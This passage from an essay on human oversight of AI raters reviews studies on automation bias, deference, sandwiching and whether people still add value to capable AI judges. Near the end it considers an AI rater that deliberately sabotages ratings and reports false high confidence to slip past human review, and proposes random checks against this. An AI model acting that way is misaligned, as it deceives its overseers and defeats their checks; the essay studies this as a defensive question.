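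Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This improved human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

AI help can make people more accurate while giving them less reason to pay attention. How much less depends on what the AI shows them. An account keeper who reads "this fund is sound, confidence 84%" may not open the contract, but if the AI shows them the clause about charges, they have already started reading it. Jain and colleagues also cited research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice.

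Deferring to the AI can be sensible. If the AI is right nine times in ten and the account keeper seven times in ten, the family gets better decisions when the account keeper accepts the AI's answer. But the approval then adds no information, so a company that trains the next assistant on those approvals is training it on the AI's answers, including its mistakes.

The best kind of help can change as people learn. After more practice, Jain and colleagues' raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer significantly affected their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered it overall. Help can also interfere with learning. Bodkin and colleagues cited experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.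 They also cited a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so some of the lost attention may be recoverable.

### Will overseers still have something to add?

Recchia and colleagues summarized a review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams typically did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern continues, adding a person to a very capable AI rater will usually make its judgments worse.

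Jain and colleagues still expected people to remain necessary, partly because AI abilities are uneven, so people may know useful things that an AI doesn't or notice errors that it misses. A system that has learned to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses might not fool a person. Xu and colleagues' results give this some support, since people and the AI noticed different signs of deception, but they also show that human judgment may add little when nobody knows which cases to send to people.

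Jain and colleagues also argued that people are the authority on what they want. Human values keep changing, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. This resembles Shah's reason for wanting continual feedback. It is a strong argument for asking the family whether it still wants a new kitchen, but not for asking it to check the AI's arithmetic. An AI that could predict the family's answers accurately, as in Christiano's counterfactual oversight, might rarely need to ask. Someone would still have to test those predictions against the family's actual answers, especially after a change the AI has never seen, such as a divorce.

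Their remaining reason was that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest colleagues than dishonest machines. This seems to me the hardest argument to dismiss. But it also means that sending people only the uncertain cases is risky, because a dishonest rater could report high confidence in whatever it wanted to get past them. Developers would need to add some random checks, or another signal that the rater doesn't control.

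These methods are still mainly experimental, and the experiments will become harder to run. Sandwiching depends on experts who can tell whether participants got the right answer, and Jain and colleagues expected reliable expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. Once no expert can do better than the AI, researchers will have no easy way to tell whether a person who overrules it is right.
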